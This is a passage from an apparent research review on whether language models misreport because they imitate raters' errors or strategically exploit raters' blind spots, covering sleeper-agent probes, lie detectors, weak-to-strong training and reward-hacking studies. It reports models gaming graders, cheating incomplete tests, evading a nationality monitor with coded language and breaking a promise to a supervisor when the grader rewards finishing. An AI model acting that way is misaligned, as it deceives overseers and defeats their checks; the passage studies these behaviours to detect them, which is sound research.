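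The sleeper-agent probe also detects only whether the prompt will set off the planted behaviour. It reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any code, so it can't detect whether the code is faulty. Wen and colleagues had no trigger to detect and tried to use a probe to separate correct from incorrect responses. The two tests therefore differed in what the probe had to detect and where it read the activations, as well as in whether the behaviour was planted. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 99.3% and chance.

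This objection also casts doubt on the original success. Anthropic's researchers found that the signal for the trigger was so prominent that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. They warned that planting the behaviour might have made the signal this prominent, and that models that became deceptive in other ways might lack it. If they are right, the near-perfect score was weak evidence about natural deception, and the later failure is unsurprising.

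Better evidence comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They argue that this makes both the successes and the failures of lie detectors hard to interpret. They therefore trained 13 models to hide something and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. For example, one model used feminine forms when translating its user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

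They compared these models with models prompted to lie, using three detectors that don't read the written reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply when asked whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
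| Classifier based on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

The poor transfer that Wen and colleagues reported can therefore occur even when the models have the correct information. But Cooney and colleagues planted all of these lies, some through prompts and others through training. If a detector that works on one kind of planted lie can fail on another, its failure on an ordinarily trained model is little evidence that natural deception is inherently different.

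The reasons for failure also varied. The first and third detectors did badly even when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so the type of lie seems to have caused their failure. The second scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training the model to hide the gender made that detector less effective. These results are a good reason for developers to test a detector on several kinds of deception before trusting it, but not a reason to prefer natural examples to planted ones.

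Natural examples may even be harder to use. Smith and colleagues expect apparent deception "in the wild" to be at least as hard to label as constructed deception, because it has more possible explanations. A model that presents a wrong answer persuasively may be mistaken, may have learned a style that raters like, or may be choosing what to say based on what it expects them to believe.

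## Why imitation and exploitation can produce the same correlation

Even if an experimenter copied a rater's natural errors perfectly, and a model trained on them misreported in all the same places, the experimenter still wouldn't know why the model did so. In the example about short programs, the rater wrongly passed 200 programs that fail only on empty input. The model wrongly passed 120 of those and misjudged 40 of the other 800. At least three mechanisms could produce these numbers.

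### Three explanations for one table

The model may have imitated the labels, which marked as working every program that fails only on empty input. If it recognises 60% of new programs of this kind, it will mark 120 of the 200 as working.

The same programs may also be difficult for both the rater and the model, in which case the table could look the same even if every training label had been correct.

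The model may instead be exploiting its rater. It detects the fault, predicts that the engineer won't try an empty input, and passes the program because that answer will earn the mark. In the other 80 cases, the fault may be obvious enough that the model predicts she will find it.

A good knowledge check removes shared difficulty, but a model with only partial knowledge can lean towards the right answer, pass the check, and then change its answer for trivial reasons. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, encountered this problem when they collected about 200,000 examples of true and false answers from eight families of models. They asked each question neutrally, asked it again under some kind of pressure, such as a user stating a wrong opinion, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. When another model reviewed the contradictions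 with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Some of the contradictions were probably due to chance, since adding a hint to a question can change a model's answer in either direction, and the original labels counted every change towards the hint as a lie.

Even a perfect knowledge check can't separate imitation from exploitation, since the model can know the right answer in both cases.

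### How little the correlation adds

Suppose the knowledge check has ruled out shared difficulty, leaving a 10% prior probability of exploitation and 90% of imitation. Suppose also that exploitation would produce a high correlation with probability 0.95 and imitation with probability 0.90. By Bayes' rule, the probability of exploitation after the experimenter finds the correlation is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.905 ≈ 10.5%.

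The experiment has raised it by half a percentage point. The inputs are made up, but the result depends mostly on one of them, the probability that imitation would produce the same correlation:

| Probability of the correlation under imitation | Probability of exploitation after finding it |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10.5% |
| 0.50 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 68% |

Repeating the experiment would help only slowly. Each independent repetition multiplies the odds of exploitation by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so reaching even odds would take 41 repetitions. Repetitions with similar models and similar errors also aren't independent, since a model that imitates one simple error will probably imitate the next.

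The correlation is much better evidence against honest reporting than for exploitation over imitation. Suppose the prior probabilities are 10% for exploitation, 60% for imitation and 30% for honest reporting, and that an honest reporter would show the correlation only 5% of the time. After the experimenter finds the correlation, the probabilities become 15%, 83% and 2%. Most of the probability that honest reporting loses goes to imitation.

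### Models that imitate by construction

A model can have both the correlation and the knowledge without being strategic, as the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues show. They separately trained each of eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of their twelve datasets. The training labels were correct if the prompt contained the name Alice, but if it contained the name Bob, they followed a systematic mistake, such as accepting a sum whose first digit is one too high.

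A model that learns this task well will have a high blind-spot correlation with Bob, because training rewarded it for copying him. It also passes a knowledge check, in which probes trained on correct labels scored about 0.86 on hard questions in Bob's contexts and 0.87 in Alice's (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Shared difficulty therefore can't explain most of Bob's errors, and imitation is enough to explain them.

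Imitation doesn't always succeed, which is one reason to put its probability of producing the correlation below 1. In one dataset, Bob takes the largest city in a region to be its capital. In another, he accepts any author with the right first name. The models had trouble learning each rule, and their answers for Bob were similar to their answers for Alice.

Training taught these models two sets of answers and attached a name to each, so changing the name also changes their answers. In several datasets, the prompt even includes a question about whether Bob thinks something is true, so the mistaken answer is arguably the correct one. The change might look like strategic exploitation, but it is evidence of strategy only if the model derived the new answer from a prediction of what a rater would accept. Stronger tests therefore give a model new information about its rater.

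Mallen and colleagues meant their models to represent any system whose training rewards false answers, whether it copies labelling errors or makes convincing sales pitches. That suited their goal of recovering the truth from the activations, which didn't require knowing why the output was false.

### Strong models trained by weak ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used mistakes that another model had actually made. Working at OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new questions. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they trained another copy of it on correct labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

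PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the gap. Across 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of it.

The rate at which student and supervisor gave the same answer was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means that they shared some mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions, a student that is always right agrees with it 60% of the time. A student that agrees with it more often than that must give some of the same wrong answers.

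Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, especially on questions the supervisor had got wrong. This surprised the researchers, since larger models have more capacity to fit the labels. In the dispute over noisy labels, Turner took the trend as a sign that more capable models learn to ignore a supervisor's mistakes. Wentworth read the same charts more pessimistically. He estimated that the supervisor was right on about 60% of questions, and that a middling student got 10% of those wrong and repeated the supervisor's answer on 70% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, the student would then get 6 wrong that the supervisor got right, and 28 wrong that the supervisor also got wrong. The phi coefficient between their errors is about 0.62, almost the same as in the example about programs.

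Wentworth attributed all 28 shared mistakes to the labels. Another commenter objected that this assumes the student would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly. Some questions are hard for both models, so the baseline should be how often a copy of the student trained on correct labels makes the same mistakes. When the student and supervisor are about the same size, that copy is nearly identical to the supervisor, so the weak labels can explain almost none of the agreement.

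The missing baseline matters for Turner's reading too. These made-up figures show how the trend could mislead:

| Student | Shares the supervisor's mistakes after weak labels | After correct labels | Effect of the weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Large | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

The large student shares fewer mistakes, but the weak labels have harmed it eight times as much. Burns and colleagues had the copies needed for this comparison but plotted agreement only for students trained on weak labels.

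Other results from the same experiments show that the labels caused some of the mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language datasets, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points. Shared difficulty can't explain that fall, because the questions didn't get harder during training. The researchers also tried a training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It worked mainly by reducing the number of copied mistakes, so the student must have been able to answer many of those questions.

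Shared difficulty also contributes to the correlation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) divides test questions by whether the weak supervisor was wrong and whether a "strong elicited" model, used to estimate what the student could already do, was wrong. Where both were wrong, students trained on weak labels were right only about 12% of the time. Counting all these shared mistakes as copying would greatly exaggerate the effect of the labels.

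Questions with several wrong options can be more informative than yes-or-no questions, because two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore separates the probability that two models are both wrong, given that at least one is, from the probability that they then choose the same wrong answer. It also corrects for agreement by chance. If a question is merely hard, one might expect wrong answers to be spread across the options.

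Even choosing the same wrong answer is weak evidence of copying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models from public leaderboards, where neither model in a pair was rating the other. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, about twice what the baselines predicted or more. More accurate models agreed more often. An experimenter who assumes that capable models make independent errors will therefore misread this agreement as copying.

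### Which errors students copy

The effect of weak labels also depends on the kind of errors they contain. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues compared errors that a student could easily simulate with errors that it couldn't. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's activations to judge answers to science questions. The supervisor used only some of the activation features and the student used all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce all of the supervisor's labels. For comparison, they made equally accurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, and they also mixed the two kinds of error.

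| Errors in the labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Easy to simulate | The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor and agreed with it on many mistakes |
| Random | The student was much more accurate than the labels |
| Easy to simulate, with random errors added | The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random errors |

In the mixed case, the student averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

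This experiment is the clearest evidence that imitation alone can produce the correlation. The students were linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. They had no information about their supervisor except its labels, and they could not represent what a rater would accept. It is therefore realistic to expect imitation to produce the correlation when errors are easy to simulate. This is less realistic for the mistakes of actual weak models, which larger students copied less often. Planted errors usually follow simple rules, so most planted-error tests are closer to the easy case, where the correlation is least informative about whether a model is imitating errors or exploiting them.

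Language models behaved similarly. Burns and colleagues corrupted the same share of labels by different rules, and the results varied widely. When they mislabelled the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a weak model's mistakes. But students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues added the weak label to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same sentence with "incorrect". Students then recovered almost none of the gap, with an average PGR of 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. Burns and colleagues describe this as trivial imitation, since the student only had to repeat a word from the prompt. But someone who saw only the trained model would find that it agreed with whatever opinion the user expressed, and could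 just as easily call that flattery.

Burns and colleagues warn that the encouraging trend in larger students may not continue. Their students had probably not learned much about how small language models go wrong, whereas future models will probably have detailed representations of human behaviour. Imitating or exploiting a human rater may therefore be easier than doing the same to a weak model, since both depend on predicting the rater's mistakes.

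### A deception score for weak-to-strong training

*Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) went further and described some of a student's errors as deception of its weak supervisor. Its evidence is more carefully controlled than a simple correlation, but the controls still don't isolate exploitation.

The supervisor taught the student to tell harmless responses from harmful ones. Yang and colleagues then gave the student a second, conflicting goal. In some runs they added a reward for preferring harmful responses, and in others they also trained the student on examples of helpfulness. The second goal made the student get some cases wrong that it would otherwise have got right, and they asked which ones. They thought it would be most worrying if these were cases that the student could judge correctly and its supervisor couldn't.

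To decide what each model knew, they trained a copy of it on correct labels. A model counted as knowing an answer if its copy gave the right response a probability of at least 0.75. The deception score is

DS = |F ∩ K| / |F|.

F is the set of questions that the student answers correctly when trained only on the supervisor's labels but incorrectly when it also has the second goal. K is the set of questions within the strong model's knowledge but outside the weak model's. In the initial experiments, where the models learned to rate responses, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5. Scores rose as the gap between the two models widened, and the same pattern appeared with other training methods and with thresholds from 0.70 to 0.85.

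Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of deception, but this test is too generous because random reversals can also produce a positive score. If K contains 20% of the questions that the student originally answered correctly, and the second goal reverses answers at random, the score will average 0.2. They partly addressed this by comparing the score with the size of K. As the strong model became more capable, the score grew faster than K did, so the reversals weren't spread evenly.

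| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| A strong copy trained on correct labels | Questions too hard for the strong model | The student, trained on weak labels, may not have learned the answer as well as the copy |
| A student trained on the same weak labels without the second goal | Mistakes caused by the weak labels alone | The weak labels may have taught some right answers only faintly |
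| Comparison with the growth of K | Reversals spread evenly over all questions | Reversals may be concentrated among faintly learned answers |
| Training only on correct labels that the supervisor was confident about | Copying of wrong labels | The student may have learned little about topics missing from those labels |

The controls exclude most shared difficulty and the simplest kind of imitation. But the student's least confident answers may also be the easiest to reverse. In the initial experiments, the student learned to match its supervisor's probabilities, so where the supervisor gave an answer only 60%, training pushed the student towards 60% too. The reward for harmful preferences then applied only when the student already leaned towards the harmful response. Uncertain answers would reverse first, and many of them would be on questions that the supervisor couldn't reliably answer.

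The paper's example fits this explanation. A user asks how to steal electricity, and the correct choice is a response that suggests legal ways to save money. A strong copy trained on correct labels gave that response a probability of 0.99, and the weak supervisor gave it 0.43. The student gave it 0.53 before the researchers added the second goal and 0.30 afterwards, which cut the odds of the right answer by about 62%. The same cut would have lowered a probability of 0.90 to about 0.77, leaving the answer correct. The student may have changed its answer because its initial probability was barely above 0.5, without representing its supervisor's knowledge.

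Yang and colleagues suggest that the student detects the limits of its supervisor's knowledge. When the labels contain probabilities, it could read those limits directly. When the labels contain only preferences, it might infer them from the pattern of right and wrong labels. Training on confident, correct labels alone didn't reduce the scores much, and they thought the student might then infer the limits from which topics were missing. This is possible, but every step requires an ability they didn't measure. A fairer comparison would match questions on how sure the student was before it had the second goal. If the student still gave up more answers on questions its supervisor didn't know than on equally uncertain questions its supervisor did know, uncertainty alone would be a less convincing explanation.

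Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their test for "spontaneous" deception, where the student has no second goal. They compared this student with a copy trained on correct labels, and the scores again rose with the capability gap. But they write that they can't fully separate deception from the effect of the larger share of wrong labels on questions that only the stronger student knows.

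*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) tries to separate mistakes the student inherited from its supervisor from other mistakes. Its main measure, "blind-spot deception", covers cases where the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is uncertain. A broader measure also includes cases where the supervisor is confidently wrong and the student may have copied it. The distinction is useful, but the student's confidence in a wrong answer isn't evidence that it knows the right one.

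### Passive, conditioned and tactical deception

The word "deception" covers both mechanisms if it means any behaviour that tends to create false beliefs. Smith and colleagues adapt a classification from research on animals that sorts behaviour by what controls it.

| Level | What controls the behaviour | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Nothing in the situation, because the misleading signal is always present | A stick insect's camouflage |
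| Conditioned | A cue in the situation, through instinct or learning | An opossum playing dead; a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice |
| Complex or tactical | The effect that the behaviour is expected to have on someone's beliefs | A poker player's bluff |

A model that has learned to approve programs that fail only on empty input belongs at the conditioned level. The programs are the cue, and approving them is the learned response. Strategic exploitation belongs at the tactical level because it depends on what the model expects the rater to believe.

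The difference is hard to observe from one situation. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may have a plan to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it carries on regardless, it has probably just learned a habit.

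Smith and colleagues found the same uncertainty in an experiment where a model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide its reason, or it might have learned a habit of writing critically about certain nationalities. They thought the habit more likely because the training task was so narrow, but said only further investigation could settle it.

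Hopkins and colleagues suspected that some of their own examples were conditioned responses too. In one setting, examples in the prompt taught a model that a star marked the right answer. The model then chose a starred wrong answer and gave a plausible explanation that never mentioned the star. The part of the computation that produced the explanation may have had no information about why the model chose the answer, so the omission may only resemble concealment.

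### Whether the mechanism matters

Some researchers think it makes little difference whether a model is strategic. If an assistant approves faulty code, the program fails whether the assistant copied a mistake or expected the engineer to miss it. The online discussion *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* includes the argument that deception matters even without intent if training consistently produces it. One of its examples is a robot hand that learned to fool the people judging it, presumably without being aware of it.

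This is right about the harm from a given false report. A developer deciding whether to use the model to check programs that may fail on empty input mainly needs to know how often the model is wrong. Smith and colleagues are interested in strategic deception, but they also accept that conditioned deception can do real damage and is worth studying.

They argue, however, that the two need different remedies. Developers can usually measure a conditioned tendency such as flattery by observing the model's behavior, then change the training to reduce it. A strategic model that understands its situation might try to defeat those measurements. The same online discussion includes a similar argument that developers can remove flattery by changing what training rewards, but can't remove the hardest forms of deceptive alignment that way. Strategic exploitation of a rater's blind spots falls somewhere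 between these cases. Better rewards may reduce it, but a model that behaves well only where it expects a check could seem to have stopped when it hasn't.

The two mechanisms should also produce different behaviour when raters change. Suppose developers replace the engineer with one who always tries empty input but overlooks programs that fail on very long input. They tell the model about her, and only later retrain it on her labels.

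| | Model that imitated the old labels | Model that exploits its rater |
|---|---|---|
| With the first engineer | Passes programs that fail on empty input | Passes programs that fail on empty input |
| Told about the new engineer, before retraining | Still passes them | Reports those faults and passes programs that fail on long input |
| After enough retraining | Passes programs that fail on long input | Passes programs that fail on long input |

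An imitator can keep repeating a rater's mistakes after that rater has left, but it learns new mistakes only from the labels. An exploiter can give kinds of false answers that no label has contained, so a developer who inspected every label would have no warning of them. After enough retraining, both models correlate with the new engineer's mistakes as strongly as they once did with the old engineer's. The two models can be told apart only while the model's information about its rater implies a different answer than the labels it learned from.

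## Experiments that try to separate imitation from exploitation

An experimenter can try to separate imitation from exploitation by changing what the model believes about its rater while keeping the training labels fixed. A model that imitates the labels should then give the same answers, while one that exploits its rater should change its false answers.

### Moving the blind spot from topic A to topic B

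Suppose again that a new engineer catches programs that fail only on empty input (topic A) but overlooks those that fail only on very long input (topic B). The training labels were wrong only on topic A, and a knowledge check has shown that the model can recognise both faults. The experimenter tells the model that the engineer will mark its answers, and that she is strong on topic A and weak on topic B. If the message mentioned only her weakness on topic B, an exploiter would have no reason to stop misreporting on topic A.

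Some made-up rates show what to look for:

| | Misreports on topic A | Misreports on topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 60% | 5% |
| Imitator, after the message | 60% | 5% |
| Exploiter, after the message | 5% | 60% |
| Mixed result | 38% | 27% |

In the mixed result, 22 of a possible 55 percentage points have moved from A to B. Exploitation may have caused 40% of the extra misreports on topic A and imitation the rest, but a pure exploiter that doubted the message, and so acted on it only 40% of the time, would produce the same figures. The experimenter therefore needs to check separately that the model believes the message, for example by asking it which programs the new engineer will pass.

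Misreports could also rise on topic B without falling on topic A. The model might be exploiting the new weakness while keeping an old habit, or it might have taken the message as a hint that passing such programs is right. To find out, the experimenter can give another copy of the model the same message, but about an engineer who won't be marking its answers. If misreports on topic B rise just as much, exploitation isn't needed to explain the increase.

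A clear result would be much more informative than the blind-spot correlation, which in the earlier example raised the probability of exploitation from 10% to only 10.5%. Suppose that an exploiter would move its misreports to topic B with probability 0.60, and that an imitator would appear to do so with probability 0.05. Observing the move would raise the probability of exploitation to

(0.60 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 57%.

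Not observing it would lower the probability to about 4.5%. A positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one, because an exploiter could fail the test for several reasons.

### Fifty-two invented errors

The most complete experiment of this kind is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model about 52 invented reward-model errors, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and measured how it behaved on the other five. The 47 correspond to topic A and the five to topic B, except that the model learned about all 52 before the training that rewarded exploitation.

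The information came from 522,670 synthetic documents in the style of paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs. They described a fictional Oxford study which found that reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate, and penalise health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. The background story stressed that users didn't share these preferences. Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents and checked the result with multiple-choice questions. The model gave the correct answers an average probability of 90%, up from 42%.

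They then trained the model on about 74,000 example responses, many of which exploited one or more of the 47 errors. Next, they used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those 47 errors and whose scores were unaffected by the other five. The researchers tried to remove every example response in which one of the five could have applied. One of the five errors was a preference for Spanish answers that contain a colour word, so they removed all the Spanish responses.

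The exploitation rate is the number of responses that exploit an error, divided by the number that had an opportunity to.

| Stage | 47 rewarded errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example responses | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The starting rates are above zero because an ordinary model sometimes puts chocolate in a recipe. Information about the errors made little difference at first. After training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them, it also exploited the others, although the simulated reward model did not reward it for doing so. A model that had learned only the rewarded behaviours would not be expected to add colour words to its Spanish.

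Marks and colleagues also trained a copy that never saw the documents. Its rate on the held-out errors rose only from 17% to 20%, so most of the main model's increase depended on the information about reward models. Two other ways of choosing the five held-out errors gave similar results.

The two groups of errors weren't perfectly separated. A manual review found a few example responses that exploited held-out errors, so the researchers trained another version without example responses. That version still came to exploit the held-out errors more often. But during reinforcement learning, a response could exploit a rewarded error and a held-out one together, and the reward would reinforce both. Marks and colleagues think the model would be likely to combine them only if it already associated both with pleasing reward models.

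### New errors described in the prompt

Held-out errors rule out simple copying of the labels, but the model may have learned to do whatever the fictional Oxford study listed, regardless of who was supposed to like it. A second test addresses this possibility by introducing errors that appeared in none of the documents.

The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models had a newly discovered preference, such as for unnecessary blocks of code or the word "riveting". The model then answered a question about a different article, such as one on solar panels. In the control condition, the article attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. The researchers measured how often the model's answers showed the preference, then subtracted the average rate for these four groups from the rate for reward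 models. If the model adopted any preference mentioned in its prompt, regardless of who held it, the difference would be about zero.

It was near zero for the original model and after training on the documents, then rose by about 11 percentage points as training rewarded the 47 errors. This rise is the study's best evidence that the model responded to what its rater would reward, because the labels, the documents and general suggestibility can't easily explain it.

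The difference also rose in the copy that had never seen the documents, although usually by less. Marks and colleagues suggest that this might be related to a general decline in the quality of that copy's answers, but they couldn't explain why a decline would make reward models' preferences more influential than mathematicians'.

### The open replication

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents. It replaced the later training with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses and makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. The resulting model exploited the held-out errors more often than it had after training on the documents alone.

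When they instead trained the model to copy the high-scoring responses, it exploited the held-out errors less often than before. They suspect that their filter missed some responses in which a held-out error could have applied but didn't, and that copying these taught the model not to exploit the error. Comparing paired responses did not teach this, because both usually lacked the held-out error. If this explanation is right, a small flaw in the filtering can hide a tendency to exploit or create a false appearance of one.

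In the test with news articles, the Llama model followed new preferences only slightly more often when the article attributed them to reward models, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The replication therefore supports the finding on held-out errors but adds little evidence that the model was responding to its rater rather than just acting on a list it had read.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited many different errors and when it read the documents, which suggests that the behaviours have a common source. But that source could again be the list, and the same feature was also active in the original Llama on ordinary text about chemistry and machine learning.

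### An objective that the documents described

Even if the Haiku model did exploit its rater, it had a lot of help from its training. The documents explained that language models can learn to exploit reward models' errors, and Marks and colleagues call this explicit discussion of the objective a significant limitation. The example responses came from a copy of the model that was instructed to maximise its reward model's score. The researchers then deleted the instructions and the copy's private planning. The final model thus learned to exploit its rater partly by imitating a copy that had been told to do so.

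Documents can influence a model's behaviour even when they contain no examples to copy. Anthropic took pretrained models and trained them further on two sets of synthetic documents, one favourable to reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) and one opposed to it. The rate of reward hacking changed, mostly within the first 64 steps of training. A model trained on documents about AI systems gaming their raters may therefore do the same, whatever it would have learned from the rewards alone.

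The experiment does show that researchers can build a model that exploits its rater, and that others can detect it. Marks and colleagues gave the finished model to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the training data and the model's weights found the answer, the fastest in 90 minutes. All three did so by finding documents about the invented errors, which ordinary training data wouldn't contain. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and failed after more than 70 hours. It couldn't rule out that training had taught the model each odd behaviour directly, so it couldn't tell imitation from exploitation.

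These results don't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. Most of the 52 errors concern style, so exploiting them rarely involves a false report.

### Opposite beliefs in two copies

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, comes closer to ordinary training. It examined several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Nobody had taught the model to tailor its answers to the grader, the automatic process that scores them.

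The researchers took two copies of the model from the same stage of training and trained them on two sets of synthetic documents with opposite contents. The documents described what a grader rewards but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no described behaviour to imitate. They checked each background story by hand to make sure it didn't describe such behaviour.

In their first attempts, the documents described the preference of only one party at a time, such as the grader or users, and this failed because the models drew further conclusions. If graders reward a certain style of code, users may well want that style too, and a model that adopts it could be trying to serve users. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The final design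 therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. Suppose that f is a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks, G is the grader and D is the developer. The measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where R is the rate at which the model's code has the feature. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

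The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during o3's training. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and European law, the gaps changed comparatively little. If training had simply made the model more responsive to documents, all of these gaps should have grown.

Style preferences are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

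| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A fixed habit of breaking promises can't explain the late result, because the two copies had the same history until they read the documents. The choice was often explicit in the late model's reasoning. Before reading any documents, the late model already broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, so the larger effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. Its good behaviour in that condition seems to have depended on the reward.

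The researchers tested the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. They also tested a version that others had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

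This is the strongest evidence so far that training can produce sensitivity to a rater without anyone intending it. It rules out imitation of fixed labels as an explanation and, because of the opposing party, most attempts to serve users. It doesn't show that deployed models behave this way, because the o3 run left out safety training. Breaking a promise also isn't quite the same as misreporting, which requires a false answer to a question. And in some settings the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them, so a small gap could mean either that the model's behavior doesn't depend on its grader or that the model didn't recall the new belief.

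### Changing the reward instead of the belief

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) changed the reward during training without telling the model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests (the corrupted reward R) and used a complete set as the true reward R\*. A program could cheat the incomplete tests in three ways, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and under 10% on the complete ones.

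At about step 180, when 40% of the model's programs were hacks, the researchers made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward. In three copies, they blocked two of the three methods of cheating. Each of these copies switched to the remaining method, which soon accounted for 85% to 91% of its hacks.

This is weaker evidence than the similar move from topic A to topic B, because the new rewards could have taught the switch. Further training reinforces whatever still earns reward, even if the model has learned nothing about how its tests work. The result rules out only a habit too rigid for further training to change.

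The study's measurements of what the model knew are more useful. The researchers periodically showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and why. Two other models scored the replies. At step 40, early in training, the model defended 82% of the hacks as correct solutions and acknowledged that 11% were wrong. By step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. Not knowing that the hacks were wrong is therefore a poor explanation for most of the later ones.

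The model kept this knowledge after it had mostly stopped cheating. When the researchers switched a copy of the model to the complete tests, hacks fell from 40% of programs to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the share of known hacks that it could fully explain stayed at about 73%. When they brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Good behaviour under the better reward therefore didn't show that the model had lost the ability to exploit the worse one. But the quick return doesn't prove that the model was waiting for an opportunity, since a habit can also be quicker to relearn than to learn.

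To find out whether the model used this knowledge, Beigi and colleagues identified directions in its activations that corresponded to judging correctness, predicting the tests' verdict and explaining an exploit. Removing all three lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Accuracy on coding problems without a test harness fell only from 61% to 59%. These results are some evidence that the hacking wasn't just a habit, since a habit shouldn't depend on a representation of the tests. But removing the directions also reduced the number of partly correct programs that passed the incomplete tests, and increased ordinary failures, so the effect wasn't specific to cheating.

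### Predicting the rater's verdict

A model needs some ability to predict what its rater will accept to exploit the rater strategically. Experimenters can test for this ability directly, and if the model lacks it, strategic exploitation is unlikely.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write plans for profiting from simulated regulations, many based on real rules with known loopholes. A second language model, acting as the simulator, read each plan, predicted its outcome and scored it. A plan could score highly by exploiting a loophole in the regulation or merely a quirk of the simulator.

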